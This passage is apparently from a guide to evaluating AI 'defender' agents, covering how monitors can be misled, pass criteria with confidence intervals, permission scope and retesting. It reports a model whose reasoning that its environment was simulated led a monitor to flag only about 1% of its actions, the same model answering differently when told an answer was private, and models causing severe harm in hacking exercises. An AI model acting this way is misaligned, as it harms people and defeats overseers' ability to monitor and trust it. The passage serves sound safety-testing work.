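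What a defender writes can also mislead its examiners. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the system flagged about 50%. The person or program that scores a defender should judge the actions and outcomes before reading the explanations.

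Asking a defender about its motives is no substitute for testing whether it holds back. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. A defender's promise to sacrifice itself may depend just as much on how the question is asked.

### What a pass permits

Before the test, the owner should decide how large a drop in success rate is acceptable and require the whole confidence interval for the drop to stay below that limit. Otherwise, a small, noisy test would be the easiest to pass. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points and each version is run 200 times. Success rates of 90% and 89% give a drop of 1 point and an interval from −5 to 7, so the boat passes. Rates of 90% and 86% give a drop of 4 points, but the interval reaches 10.4, so the owner needs more runs before relying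 on the boat.

A pass justifies using that version of the defender, with the same instructions, tools and permissions, against attacks and hazards like those in the test. It doesn't justify giving a network agent permissions on more machines, since the test didn't cover the damage it could then do or the risks it would face. Even a defender that never holds back in 200 independent runs could still hold back in about 1.5% of similar attacks, so the owner needs a fallback, such as an alarm that calls a person when the defender does nothing about a confirmed intrusion.

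OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its own tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's pre-release testing didn't predict the severity of the Mythos 5 incident. It had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. An owner can look for similar gaps by including attacks that the defender can't stop within its permissions. The correct response to these attacks is to report the problem and ask for help.

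The owner should retest whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions change. Newer models aren't reliably safer. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the share of runs with severe harm rose from 22% for Opus 4.7 to 39% for Opus 4.8, then fell to 31% for Opus 5. If a provider can update a model without notice, the owner should lock the model to one version where possible and otherwise run a smaller test on a schedule.

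An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs retesting after any change to its rewards, its discount factor or the way its training handles termination. Any defender needs retesting when its circumstances move outside the tested range, for example because the owner has only one boat left or attackers have found a new way to disable the defender. A defender that stood by during an attack also needs retesting, starting with a reconstruction of that attack in all three versions. The other scenarios should be new each time, because a defender trained on the old ones could pass by recognising them.
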